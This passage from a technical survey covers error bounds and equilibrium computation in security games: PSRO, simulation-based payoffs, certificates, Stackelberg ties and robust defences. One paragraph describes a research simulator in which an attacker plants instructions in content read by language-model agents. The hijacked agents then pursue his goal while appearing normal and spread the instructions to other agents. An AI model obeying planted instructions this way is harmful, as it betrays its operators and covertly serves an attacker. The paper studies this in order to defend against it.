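Bahamondes and Dahan warn that neither of their algorithms is guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium in games that are not zero-sum, even with exact best responses. Security games with a single attack avoid this problem because they can be transformed into zero-sum games. A different method would be needed if the attacker could make several attacks and had goals that were not simply the opposite of the defender's.

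## How is the error measured when payoffs come from a simulator?

All the methods so far rely on a formula for the defender's loss. In the monitoring game, anyone can calculate the loss from the sensor placement and the target. A company defending a computer network usually has no such formula. To learn how well a defence works against an attacker who adapts during the attack, its analysts have to simulate both sides acting on the network and average many runs, because chance affects the outcome. Game theorists call a game whose payoffs are estimated this way a simulation-based game.

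A pure strategy in such a game is a policy, a complete rule for choosing each action from what the player has observed so far. The policy is often a neural network, and there are far too many possible policies to list or to search with an integer program. The analyst therefore must estimate payoffs and approximate best responses, and both add to the error.

### Training a response

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a version of double oracle that trains its best responses. Each player starts with one policy that acts at random. The analyst then repeats three steps:

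1. Simulate every pair of policies on the two players' lists and estimate the payoffs.
2. Solve the resulting table, which gives each player a mixture of policies.
3. Train a new policy for each player against the opponent's mixture, and add it to that player's list.

The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error to earn a higher reward. This is possible because a fixed opponent is part of the environment, so only one player has to learn at a time.

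In *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) use trained responses for cyber defence because exact ones are intractable in their simulator. They state double oracle's guarantee of reaching an equilibrium only for exact responses. With trained responses, a run can stop because neither new policy beats the current mixture, either because the mixture is close to equilibrium or because training missed a better policy.

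### What a trained attacker can show

If a trained attacker causes a loss of 0.4, the defender's worst-case loss U is at least 0.4, apart from random error in the simulation. It could be much larger, because a better attacker may exist. Similarly, the attacker's gain against a trained defender is only an upper bound on the attacker's guaranteed gain G. Subtracting this gain from the measured loss therefore gives a lower bound on U − G, but a certified gap must be an upper bound.

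In the three-component network, suppose the defender splits her time between v1 and v2. An attacker who has learned in training only to hit e2 never succeeds, so the defence looks perfect, even though an attack on e1 would succeed half the time. A single good attack is enough to show that a defence is weak, so a proof that it is strong has to cover every attack.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how much of the true error a trained opponent misses, using games where they could also compute the exact sum of the two players' regrets. In two small games, Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, the trained opponents found between 86% and 99.6% of the true total. They also tested three deliberately poor strategies in a larger poker game. Against one that always calls, training found only 69% of the true figure, while an older method based on a hand-written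 poker rule found 99%. Against one that acts at random, training found 99% and the older method 65%. Both methods give lower bounds, so an analyst can run several such methods and keep the highest result.

Playing a policy against a strong opponent is a weaker test than training an opponent to exploit it. In Leduc poker, a nearly optimal player beat one learned policy by a total of 1.44 over the two seats, but an opponent trained to exploit that policy won 4.46. The maximum possible was 4.78.

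### From payoff errors to epsilon

Now suppose that the lists of policies are fixed and only the payoffs are uncertain. Let L be the true loss and L̂ the estimate, and suppose that they differ by at most τ (tau) for every pair of policies. The analyst solves the estimated game exactly and gets the mixtures p and q. If the attacker switches to any policy a on his list, then

L(p, a) ≤ L̂(p, a) + τ ≤ L̂(p, q) + τ ≤ L(p, q) + 2τ.

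The outer steps each apply the limit on payoff errors to one of the losses, and the middle step holds because q is a best response to p in the estimated game. The same argument works for the defender, so neither player's regret exceeds 2τ, the same limit as for errors in the criticalities. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues prove this for any number of players, whether or not the game is zero-sum, in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018).

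In a zero-sum game, the defender's shortfall is also at most 2τ, rather than the 4τ implied by the general link between regret and shortfall. This is because her worst-case loss exceeds the value of the estimated game by at most τ, and the value of the estimated game exceeds that of the true game by at most τ.

The number of simulation runs determines τ. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the average of n independent runs differs from the true value by more than τ with probability at most 2e^(−2τ²n). Tuyls and colleagues applied this bound to three versions of the Go program AlphaGo, using between 63 and 133 games per pair. The probability that every estimated win rate was within 0.15 of the true rate was at least 78%, so the equilibrium they computed had an ε of 0.3.

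The number of runs needed rises quickly with precision. For a poker game with three policies per player and payoffs between −13 and 13, they calculated that reaching τ = 0.05 with 95% confidence would take 886,000 runs for each of the nine policy pairs. That target is very strict, at only 0.2% of the payoff range. A τ of 5% of the range would take about 1,300 runs per pair.

Even when payoffs are estimated very accurately, the worst equilibrium of the estimated game can be arbitrarily better or worse than that of the true game, as *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) points out. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, where all equilibria have the same value, but many models of cyber defence are not zero-sum.

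### Errors in policies that nobody uses

The 2τ bound depends on the worst estimate in the table, even if that estimate concerns two policies that neither side uses. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) proves a bound that weights each error by how often the opponent uses the policy involved.

Let E(S, a) be the size of the error in the estimated loss when defence policy S meets attack policy a. The defender's regret is at most

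(the largest value over all S of Σ q(a)E(S, a)) + Σ p(S)q(a)E(S, a),

where the first sum runs over the attack policies and the second over all pairs. The first term covers the policy she might switch to, and the second covers the mixture she has now. An error in a column that the attacker never uses has a weight of zero in both. The attacker's regret has a matching bound, in which the defender's probabilities p weight the errors in each column. For games that are not zero-sum, each player's bound uses the errors in that player's own payoffs.

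Here is a table of estimated losses for three policies on each side, with the equilibrium probabilities in brackets:

| | a1 (1/2) | a2 (1/2) | a3 (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **d1 (1/2)** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **d2 (1/2)** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **d3 (0)** | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The expected loss is 0.4. The defender avoids d3 because it would lose 0.55 on average, and the attacker avoids a3 because it would gain only 0.1. Now suppose that one estimate is wrong and the others are exact:

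| Wrong entry | Estimate | Truth | 2τ bound | Weighted bound | Actual exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d3 against a3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| d3 against a1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| d3 against a1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the top row, neither side uses its policy, so a large error does no harm. The 2τ bound is 1.2, which is useless when no loss can exceed 1. In the middle row, the defender doesn't use d3 but the attacker does use a1, and the error matters because it hides that d3 would lose only 0.25 against the attacker's mixture.

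The bottom row has an error in the opposite direction. The simulation made d3 look better than it is, but the defender had already rejected it. Lanier and colleagues also give a version of the bound that accounts for direction. A player has regret only if the estimates make an alternative look too bad or the current mixture look too good, so this version of the bound is zero for the bottom row.

To remove the effect of prediction errors on both players' regrets, the analyst needs to simulate every defence policy against each attack policy in use, and every attack policy against each defence policy in use. With 21 policies per side and two in use on each, that is 80 of the 441 pairs. With 12 in use on each side, it is 360.

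### Choosing the next pair to simulate

Lanier and colleagues use this result in a method called regret-weighted payoff sampling. In each round of PSRO, the method simulates only some of the new pairs and predicts the payoffs of the others using three small neural networks trained on every pair simulated so far. It uses the disagreement between the networks as a measure of uncertainty.

The method then has to guess which policies the equilibrium will use. It solves 32 versions of the game, drawing the missing payoffs at random from the range of predictions, and averages each player's probabilities over the 32 solutions. The score of a pair is

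defender's average probability × attacker's average probability × uncertainty.

Suppose one pair has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while another has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.3. Multiplying each pair's three numbers gives scores of 0.02 and 0.00075, so the method simulates the first pair even though its payoffs are less uncertain.

The early guesses may be wrong, so the method mixes the average probabilities with a uniform distribution, which gives every policy some weight. It also makes 15% of its choices at random. Lanier and colleagues prove that some randomness is necessary, because the networks receive only a short description of each policy, and two policies can have the same description but very different payoffs. A fixed rule that relies on the descriptions and past results could therefore keep missing the one attack that breaks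 the defence.

### Tests with known payoffs

Lanier and colleagues first tested the method on two non-zero-sum games, each with a known 21 × 21 payoff table, so they could measure exploitability exactly. One is a synthetic game in which each policy has a hidden quality that determines its payoffs. The other is Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides five soldiers among three fields and tries to outnumber the opponent on the most valuable ones.

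Each test ran PSRO for twelve rounds and repeated this with 16 random seeds. The lists grew from three to 14 policies per side, and the methods on a budget could simulate only 5% of the pairs in each round. The table gives the average exploitability at the end, as a fraction of the payoff range:

| Method | Simulation runs | Synthetic game | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-weighted sampling | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
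| Minimum-regret-first search | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Random pairs | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Every pair (full rebuild) | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

Minimum-regret-first search is an older method that checks the alternatives to the most promising pairs of policies. The new method did clearly better than it in both games. The full rebuild, which simulates every pair, did better than both on Colonel Blotto. On the synthetic game, the new method's lead over the full rebuild was not statistically significant.

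The difference between the games fits the theory. The synthetic game's equilibrium uses only two policies per side, so most policy pairs don't matter. Colonel Blotto's equilibrium uses 12, and its payoffs are harder to predict.

Predicting payoffs accounted for 62% of the gain over random sampling, and the choice of pairs accounted for the other 38%. The result also depends on how well the descriptions reflect what the policies do. In a smaller test on the synthetic game with five seeds, the new method had an error of 0.045, compared with 0.053 for minimum-regret-first search. When Lanier and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random numbers, the new method's error rose to 0.060, slightly worse than that of minimum-regret-first search.

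### What the analyst can prove

In 240 further runs with fixed lists, the 2τ bound was typically 11.4 times the actual exploitability, and the sharpest weighted bound was 2.3 times as large. An analyst with a real simulator cannot calculate either, because both require the true payoffs. (The conclusion of the study suggests otherwise, but its analysis of the bounds is clear on this point.)

Lanier and colleagues therefore add a certificate that uses only simulated results. Wherever a player might switch to an unsimulated pair, it assumes the highest possible payoff for that player. It also allows for random error in the simulated pairs.

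The certificate was correct in all 48 test runs but very loose. Its upper bound on exploitability was about 0.94 in two versions of the synthetic game and 0.52 in Colonel Blotto, while the average exploitability was between 0.017 and 0.062. Four runs per pair were enough to find a good strategy but far too few to prove that it was good, because the allowance for random error alone was 0.48.

More runs would tighten it. In the synthetic game, once the analyst has simulated the 80 pairs that matter, the costs would be:

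| Certified exploitability | Runs per pair | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 1,280 |
| 0.10 | 101 | 8,080 |
| 0.05 | 408 | 32,640 |

The full rebuild, which simulates all 441 pairs four times, takes 1,764 runs. Certifying an error of 0.05 takes about 18 times as many, even though the actual error is already below 0.05.

### Certificates for sequential games

When the players move in turn, the analyst may be able to prove more by looking inside the policies. The possible courses of such a game form a tree that branches at every decision. In *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2020) explore only part of the tree and bound the payoffs in each unexplored branch from above and below.

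If a defence keeps the expected loss to 0.4 in the explored part of the game, and no outcome in an unexplored branch has a loss above 0.3, the attacker can't gain by entering that branch. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know what happens there. In general, she gets an upper bound on U by computing the attacker's best response as if every unexplored branch had its highest possible loss. She then gets a lower bound on G by computing the defender's best response with the lowest possible losses. The difference between the two bounds is a certified gap, which Zhang and Sandholm use as their ε, and the sum of the two regrets can't exceed it. Checking the gap takes time proportional to the size of the explored part.

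To find a certificate in a zero-sum game, their algorithm solves the explored part twice, once with the upper bounds and once with the lower bounds. It then explores any unexplored branches that the players would reach if each were optimistic about the unknown payoffs. If they would reach no unexplored branches, the algorithm has found an exact equilibrium.

In tests on standard games, all the certificates were exact (ε = 0). The certificate for a search game with 234,705 positions needed only 5.8% of them, and the one for the largest version of Leduc poker needed 9.4%. That version allows unlimited raises, so its full tree is infinite, and the 9.4% is the share of a tree with at most 12 raises in a row. For the card game Goofspiel with prizes in random order, the certificate still needed 21.7% of 8.5 million positions.

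Some games have no small certificate. Zhang and Sandholm's example is a repeated guessing game in which one player learns the other's choice after each round, but not the reverse. For small ε, a certificate must include almost the whole tree. The method also requires correct payoff bounds for every branch and a simulator that can start from any position. If the analyst has to estimate the probabilities of chance events by sampling, an error of up to τ in the expected payoffs adds 2τ to ε, as it does for payoff tables.

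### Simulated computer networks

The equilibria of cyber-defence simulators are rarely known. Lanier and colleagues tested their sampling method on CyGym, in which an attacker takes over computers on a network and a defender responds while seeing only part of the network. They also built the Agentic Network Security Game, a simulator in which every node is an agent run by a large language model.

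In the new game, the attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read. The agent then pursues the attacker's goal, often while finishing its assigned work, so its behavior may look normal. It can also pass the instructions on to other agents. The defender can audit an agent, give it new instructions, reset it or cut it off from the others. The attacker doesn't see resets, so he must probe the agents to learn which ones he still controls.

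These tests were much smaller. For CyGym, each side had six policies, and the methods started with the payoffs for 25 of the 36 pairs. For the agent network, each side had seven policies, and the methods started with the payoffs for 36 of the 49 pairs. In both cases, regret-weighted sampling reached its lowest error after simulating one new pair. On the agent network, a version of the method that chose pairs at random needed four. On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, all the methods that were able to simulate a pair did about equally well, because the differences between policies were smaller than the random variation between runs.

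Lanier and colleagues measured these errors only against the fixed pool of policies. An exploitability of zero on the agent network would mean that none of the seven attack policies could do better against the defender's mixture, but a newly trained attacker still might. For CyGym, even the reference payoffs were estimates from 16 runs per pair.

### Police pursuits

Learned strategies are also common in urban network security games, in which several police officers try to catch a fugitive before he reaches an exit from the city. *GraphChase* (Zhuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a common platform for testing them. The fugitive usually chooses a route in advance, so the true worst case is the route on which the police are least likely to catch him.

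A large map has too many routes to check, so Zhuang and colleagues report a "pseudo worst-case utility". For each exit, they pick several routes at random and average the police's results, then take the lowest of these averages. Apart from random variation, this figure is never lower than the true worst case, and it can be much higher. If the police always catch the fugitive on nine of ten routes to an exit and never on the tenth, the average is 0.9, but a fugitive who knows this will take the tenth route and always escape.

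The table shows the results for two methods based on PSRO:

| Map | Junctions | Grasper | Pretrained PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney Opera House | 65 | 0.996 | 0.964 |
| Mumbai | 71 | 0.992 | 0.927 |
| Singapore | 158 | 0.997 | 0.925 |
| Scotland Yard | 200 | 0.988 | 0.157 |
| Times Square | 242 | 0 | 0 |
| Manhattan | 620 | 0.590 | 0.131 |

The low scores are more conclusive than the high ones because the true worst case is probably no better than the score. Even with a score of 0.99, there may be a route on which the police do badly. But a low score doesn't measure the error either, since nobody computed the best possible result for these maps. Zhuang and colleagues did compute it for some small grids. On a 7 × 7 grid where the best possible capture rate is 0.5, both methods scored about 0.485.

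Another experiment used a map of Mumbai with realistic travel times and fugitives who could change their route. A simple rule that sends officers to the most threatened exits caught two scripted fugitives in all 1,000 simulations. It succeeded only 2.9% of the time against a fugitive trained by reinforcement learning, a weakness that testing on the scripted fugitives alone would have missed.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of Grasper in *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*. Grasper assumes that the fugitive always takes the shortest path to his chosen exit, which could make its police easier for a clever fugitive to exploit. Their method trains one policy on many maps, against an equilibrium opponent on each.

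For maps without exits, Lu and colleagues compute this opponent by working backwards from the positions in which the police have caught the fugitive. If an equilibrium without randomisation exists, the calculation finds it exactly. The running time is roughly proportional to the number of positions. A map with 100 junctions has a million positions with two officers and a fugitive, and a trillion with five officers. For maps with exits, they use an approximate opponent that assigns officers to exits.

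They argue that a robust policy should do well against the equilibrium opponent on every map, and they reject policies that don't. But a policy can pass this test and still be easy to exploit, like the fixed sensor in the three-component network.

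## When can a small error still leave the defender exposed?

The defender's worst-case loss U covers every possible attacker if the analyst calculates it from the defender's own losses. In many security games, though, the analyst uses an estimate of what the attacker wants to predict where he will strike. If the attacker's gains don't equal the defender's losses, an analyst who relies on this prediction can miss a large possible loss, even when epsilon is zero.

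### Committing first

In a Stackelberg game, the attacker observes the defender's probabilities before choosing a target. The usual solution is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the attacker plays a best response and breaks ties in the defender's favour. The defender chooses the probabilities that maximise her expected payoff given that response.

In a zero-sum game the last assumption is harmless, because any targets that give the attacker the same payoff also give the defender the same payoff. Xu gives fare inspection on a metro as a natural example. An evader who is caught pays the operator a fine, and an evader who is not caught keeps the fare that the operator loses. Nash and Stackelberg equilibria give the same payoffs in zero-sum games.

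*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* proves that, in games that are not zero-sum, the defender's Stackelberg strategies are also Nash strategies if there is only one attack and each guard may cover any part of a schedule instead of all of it. Airport checkpoints meet the second condition, but air marshals don't because they have to fly complete tours.

In an example from the same paper, a single guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the attacker has no interest in the second pair. Target 1 is worth 5 to him unguarded and 2 guarded, while target 2 is worth 4 unguarded and 3 guarded. The defender gains at least 9 if he attacks target 1 and loses at least 2 if he attacks target 2. If she always guards the first pair, he attacks target 2 and she loses 2. If she guards it only half the time, both targets are worth 3.5 to him, and with ties broken in her favour he attacks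 target 1 and she gains 9.5. She therefore does better by spending half her time on targets that nobody will attack, but only if the attacker can observe her strategy. If he can't, she should always guard the first pair.

In the paper's experiments, such conflicts were extremely rare with one attack, even when the schedules broke the condition, but much more common with several. In one example, a defender with one guard and three targets faces an attacker who attacks two targets at once. She loses 10 if he attacks the first target while it is guarded and 11 if it is unguarded, so guarding it barely reduces the damage. She loses 3 if he attacks either of the others while it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. Her Nash strategy never guards the first target, and she loses 12.5 on average. Her Stackelberg strategy guards it two-thirds of the time to deter him, which lowers her average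 loss to 5 if he attacks the other two. But this strategy makes all three targets equally attractive to him, and if he attacks the first target and one other, she loses 12.8 on average.

### Two targets and a tie

A game with two targets and one guard illustrates the danger from ties. The attacker gains 1 from either target if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. The defender loses 1 if he succeeds at the first target and 10 if he succeeds at the second. Her strong Stackelberg strategy is to guard each target half the time, because guarding the second less would make him prefer it and raise her average loss above 5, while guarding it more would let him succeed more often at the first.

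Her loss under this defence depends entirely on what he does with the tie:

| Attacker's choice | His expected gain | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first target | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The first target 10 times out of 11 | 0.5 | 0.909 |
| Each target half the time | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Always the second target | 0.5 | 5 |

The attacker's regret is zero in every row. In the second row the defender's regret is also zero, so that pair is an exact Nash equilibrium. Epsilon limits how much the attacker could gain by switching, but not how much the defender could lose if he switched without gaining anything.

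The defender's standard answer is to break the tie herself. If she guards the second target 51% of the time, the attacker gains 0.51 from the first and 0.49 from the second, so he attacks the first and she loses 0.51. This removes the jump in her loss if the attacker always takes the larger gain. But an attacker willing to give up 0.02 can still attack the second target, and she then loses 4.9. He has to give up even less if she shifts her coverage by a smaller amount.

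If the attacker breaks ties against the defender, she also has no best defence, because every defence can be improved on. She can bring her loss as close to 0.5 as she likes by making the shift smaller, but if she makes no shift at all, her loss jumps to 5. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) constructs a similar game, in which the defender's payoff rises towards 1 as she approaches the tie and drops to 0 when she reaches it.

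We should expect ties like this. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) considers games in which the payoffs of the leader, the player who commits first, are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. It proves that, except in zero-sum games, the leader's optimal strategy is with probability 1 either pure or unstable, meaning that the other player has an equally good reply that hurts the leader. The theorem doesn't directly cover large security games, whose payoff tables repeat a few numbers many times, but ties arise in them for the same reason. The defender keeps moving protection away from the target she wants the attacker to choose until another target becomes just as attractive to him.

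Bulinski and colleagues also point out that a small shift is not always possible. Restrictions on the defender's schedules can prevent her from making the attacker strictly prefer the target she wants attacked.

### Planning for a nearly indifferent attacker

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, build the attacker's possible sacrifice into the model. They assume that he may choose any target whose expected gain is less than δ below the best available, and that he chooses the one that hurts the defender most. A δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium is her best strategy under this assumption. For the two targets it gives:

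| Sacrifice δ | Time at the second target | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 51% | 0.51 |
| 0.10 | 55% | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 75% | 0.75 |
| No limit | 91% | 0.909 |

The defender gives up very little to rule out a loss of about 5. Even with the strategy in the last row, her loss is at most 0.41 above the most optimistic prediction, whatever the attacker wants. That strategy solves the zero-sum game in which the attacker tries to maximise her losses, so an analyst who solves the game only approximately can again use the certified gap to limit the defender's shortfall.

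More generally, the defender can mix two strategies to make her preferred target better for the attacker by at least δ, so that he will not choose another. Let Δ be the largest margin by which she can make any target she chooses better for him than all the others. She plays her original Stackelberg strategy with weight 1 − δ/Δ, and the strategy that steers him most strongly towards her preferred target with weight δ/Δ. Here Δ is 1, because she can guard the second target all the time. For δ = 0.1, she guards it 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55% of the time, as in the table.

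Gan and colleagues prove that this lowers her payoff by at most δ/Δ when all payoffs are between 0 and 1. In the example, her losses range up to 10, so the bound would allow her loss to increase by 1 when δ = 0.1, but it actually increases by 0.05. The guarantee requires δ to be smaller than Δ. At larger values, her payoff can drop suddenly as δ grows.

An ordinary strong Stackelberg equilibrium takes polynomial time to compute from a payoff table, but even getting within 1/(2n) of the best robust payoff is NP-hard, where n is the number of options the attacker has. Gan and colleagues also construct a game in which both simpler alternatives, the ordinary Stackelberg strategy and the fully cautious one, fall short by at least a quarter of the payoff range.

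### Approximate solutions and helpful attackers

An approximate Stackelberg equilibrium may assume that a nearly indifferent attacker will help the defender. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of this kind. It requires the attack to be within ε of the attacker's best, and the defender to come within ε of what she could achieve if he always chose whichever of his nearly best attacks suited her most.

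In the two-target game with ε = 0.02, the defender could guard the first target 51% of the time and the second 49%. If the attacker chooses the first target, he gains 0.49, which is within 0.02 of the most he could gain, and she loses 0.49. This pair of strategies satisfies the definition. But an attacker who maximises his gain will attack the second target, and she will lose 5.1.

Mutzari and colleagues use the definition for a city that sends up its own drones to intercept attacking ones. Each attacking drone has a limited battery and can make a limited number of strikes. Their algorithm, S2D2, divides the city into neighbourhoods, solves a game with one drone on each side in each neighbourhood, and then decides how often to send a defending drone to each. Under certain conditions, confining the drones to neighbourhoods adds an error of at most

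ε = 2tAP,

where t is the value below which the algorithm ignores a target, A is the number of attacking drones and P is the number of strikes each can make. With t = 1, five drones and two strikes each, ε is 20. If the important targets are worth 50 each, ten successful strikes would be worth 500, so this is an error of 4%.

How much that 4% protects the city depends on how closely the two sides' payoffs match. If the attacker's rewards equal the city's losses, he gains at most 20 by switching to a better attack, so the city loses at most 20 more. If they differ, as the model allows, the city could lose far more from his switch. The conditions are also demanding. For example, there must be more than four times as many neighbourhoods as either side has drones.

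S2D2 also runs on cities that don't meet the conditions, but without the guarantee. In tests on 80 real cities, it did better than greedy methods based on earlier work, and small changes to the payoffs changed the defender's results roughly in proportion. This is reassuring about small errors in the payoff estimates, but the payoff test didn't let the attacker choose the most harmful of his nearly best plans.

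### Wrong estimates

Epsilon measures how accurately the analyst has solved the model, so it doesn't cover mistakes in the criticalities. In a zero-sum game, errors of up to τ in the criticalities add at most 2τ to the shortfall. In the earlier network, with one sensor and components of criticality 1 and 0.2, the sensor spends 5/6 of its time at the critical component. If the minor component's true criticality is 0.5, the defender's worst-case loss is 0.417, while the best possible is 0.333. Her strategy is an exact equilibrium of the model, but its real shortfall is 0.083.

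If the defender knows only that the minor component's criticality lies between 0.2 and 0.5, she can solve the game with 0.5. Her worst-case loss is then at most 0.333 across that range. However, it is still 0.333 if the true value is 0.2, when she could have kept it to 0.167. This approach doesn't help with a component that the analyst has left out of the game.

When the game is not zero-sum, a small mistake about the attacker's payoffs can do much more harm. If the second target is worth 1.02 to him instead of 1, he strictly prefers it under equal coverage instead of being indifferent, and the defender loses 5. Gan and colleagues observe that such errors have the same effect as a small sacrifice by the attacker. If each of his payoffs could be wrong by up to τ, then in the model, the target he truly prefers can look at most 2τ worse than the best one. With τ = 0.02, the defender can plan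 for a sacrifice of 0.04, guard the second target 52% of the time and lose 0.52. If she doesn't know his payoffs at all, she can fall back on the zero-sum game based on her own losses.

### Attackers who do not optimise

If a defender's strategy keeps her worst-case losses low, an attacker who chooses badly cannot hurt her much, though she may miss a chance to exploit his habits. But if she relies on predicting that he will optimise, his mistakes can cause her large losses.

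Quantal response is a common model of such mistakes. The attacker chooses each target with probability proportional to e^(λg), where g is his expected gain from it and λ measures how carefully he chooses. At λ = 0 he picks at random, and as λ grows he approaches a best response. But if the defender covers the two targets equally, his expected gains are tied, so he attacks each half the time however large λ is, and her average loss is 2.75. If she knows λ is 10, she should guard the second target about 70% of the time, which reduces her average loss to 0.74.

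In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on simulated networks in which the defender places honeypots, decoys that trap an attacker. On a network of 16 nodes, the strong Stackelberg strategy left five targets exactly tied. The predicted loss was 76.9, but the loss against quantal attackers was about 77.4. With an older system for scoring the severity of software flaws, nine targets were tied, and the loss was about 80 instead of the predicted 63.1.

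A strategy designed for quantal attackers did better in all 144 comparisons, even when the defender had the wrong value of λ. But with the newer scores, its advantage on this network was at most 0.49, less than 1% of the loss. The gains of 46% to 175% that Rahman and colleagues highlight come from separate tests with rescaled payoffs.

They also tried 18 attackers, some of whom followed quite different rules. The quantal strategy clearly won against 12, including those who broke near-ties against the defender, where its advantage reached 1.08. It lost against four, by 0.12 to 0.24. These four usually or always concentrated on a single best target, so hedging slightly hurt the defender. That small loss seems acceptable for a defender who doesn't know which kind of attacker she faces.

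All of these attackers were simulated. PROTECT, the Coast Guard's patrol system, already uses a quantal model in the field, but attacks on ports are too rare to show whether the model describes real attackers well. Fare evasion is common enough to measure, so a transit operator could alternate computed and human-made inspection schedules and compare evasion rates. It would need to measure evasion separately from fines, because a schedule that deters evaders also leaves fewer to catch.

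### Rare catastrophes

An expected loss, even an accurate one, is an average. A loss of 1 every day and a 1% daily chance of losing 100 have the same expected loss, so epsilon does not distinguish between them. The difference matters to a defender who could not recover from losing 100.

Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, studies players who give bad outcomes extra weight. His main example is entropic utility. Written for losses, it replaces the average with

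(1/θ) ln(Σ p_k e^(θℓ_k)),

where p_k is the probability of a loss ℓ_k and a larger θ puts more weight on large losses. With θ = 0.05, the steady loss of 1 still counts as 1, but the 1% chance of losing 100 counts as about 18.

A risk-averse attacker may strictly prefer a mixed attack, so checking attacks on single targets is no longer enough. In Sinha's tests with data from a national park in Cameroon, more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, and the defender had to move her patrols in response. Even approximate equilibria of these games are NP-hard to compute.

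However, Sinha applies the extra weight only to uncertainty in the environment, after averaging over the players' own random choices. The weighting therefore doesn't account for days when the defender's random draw leaves the most critical component unwatched.

In the basic monitoring game, the defender can account for that day by changing the criticalities. If component e goes unwatched with probability m_e, the average of e^(θ × loss) under an attack on it is 1 + m_e(e^(θw_e) − 1). She minimizes the largest of these averages by solving the same game with each criticality w_e replaced by e^(θw_e) − 1.

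With one sensor, θ = 5, and components of criticality 1 and 0.2, the sensor now spends 98.8% of its time at the more critical component instead of 83.3%. That component goes unwatched about one day in 87 instead of one day in six, but the worst average loss rises from 0.167 to 0.198. Judged by average loss alone, the new defence falls short by 0.031, though it may be what a cautious defender wants.
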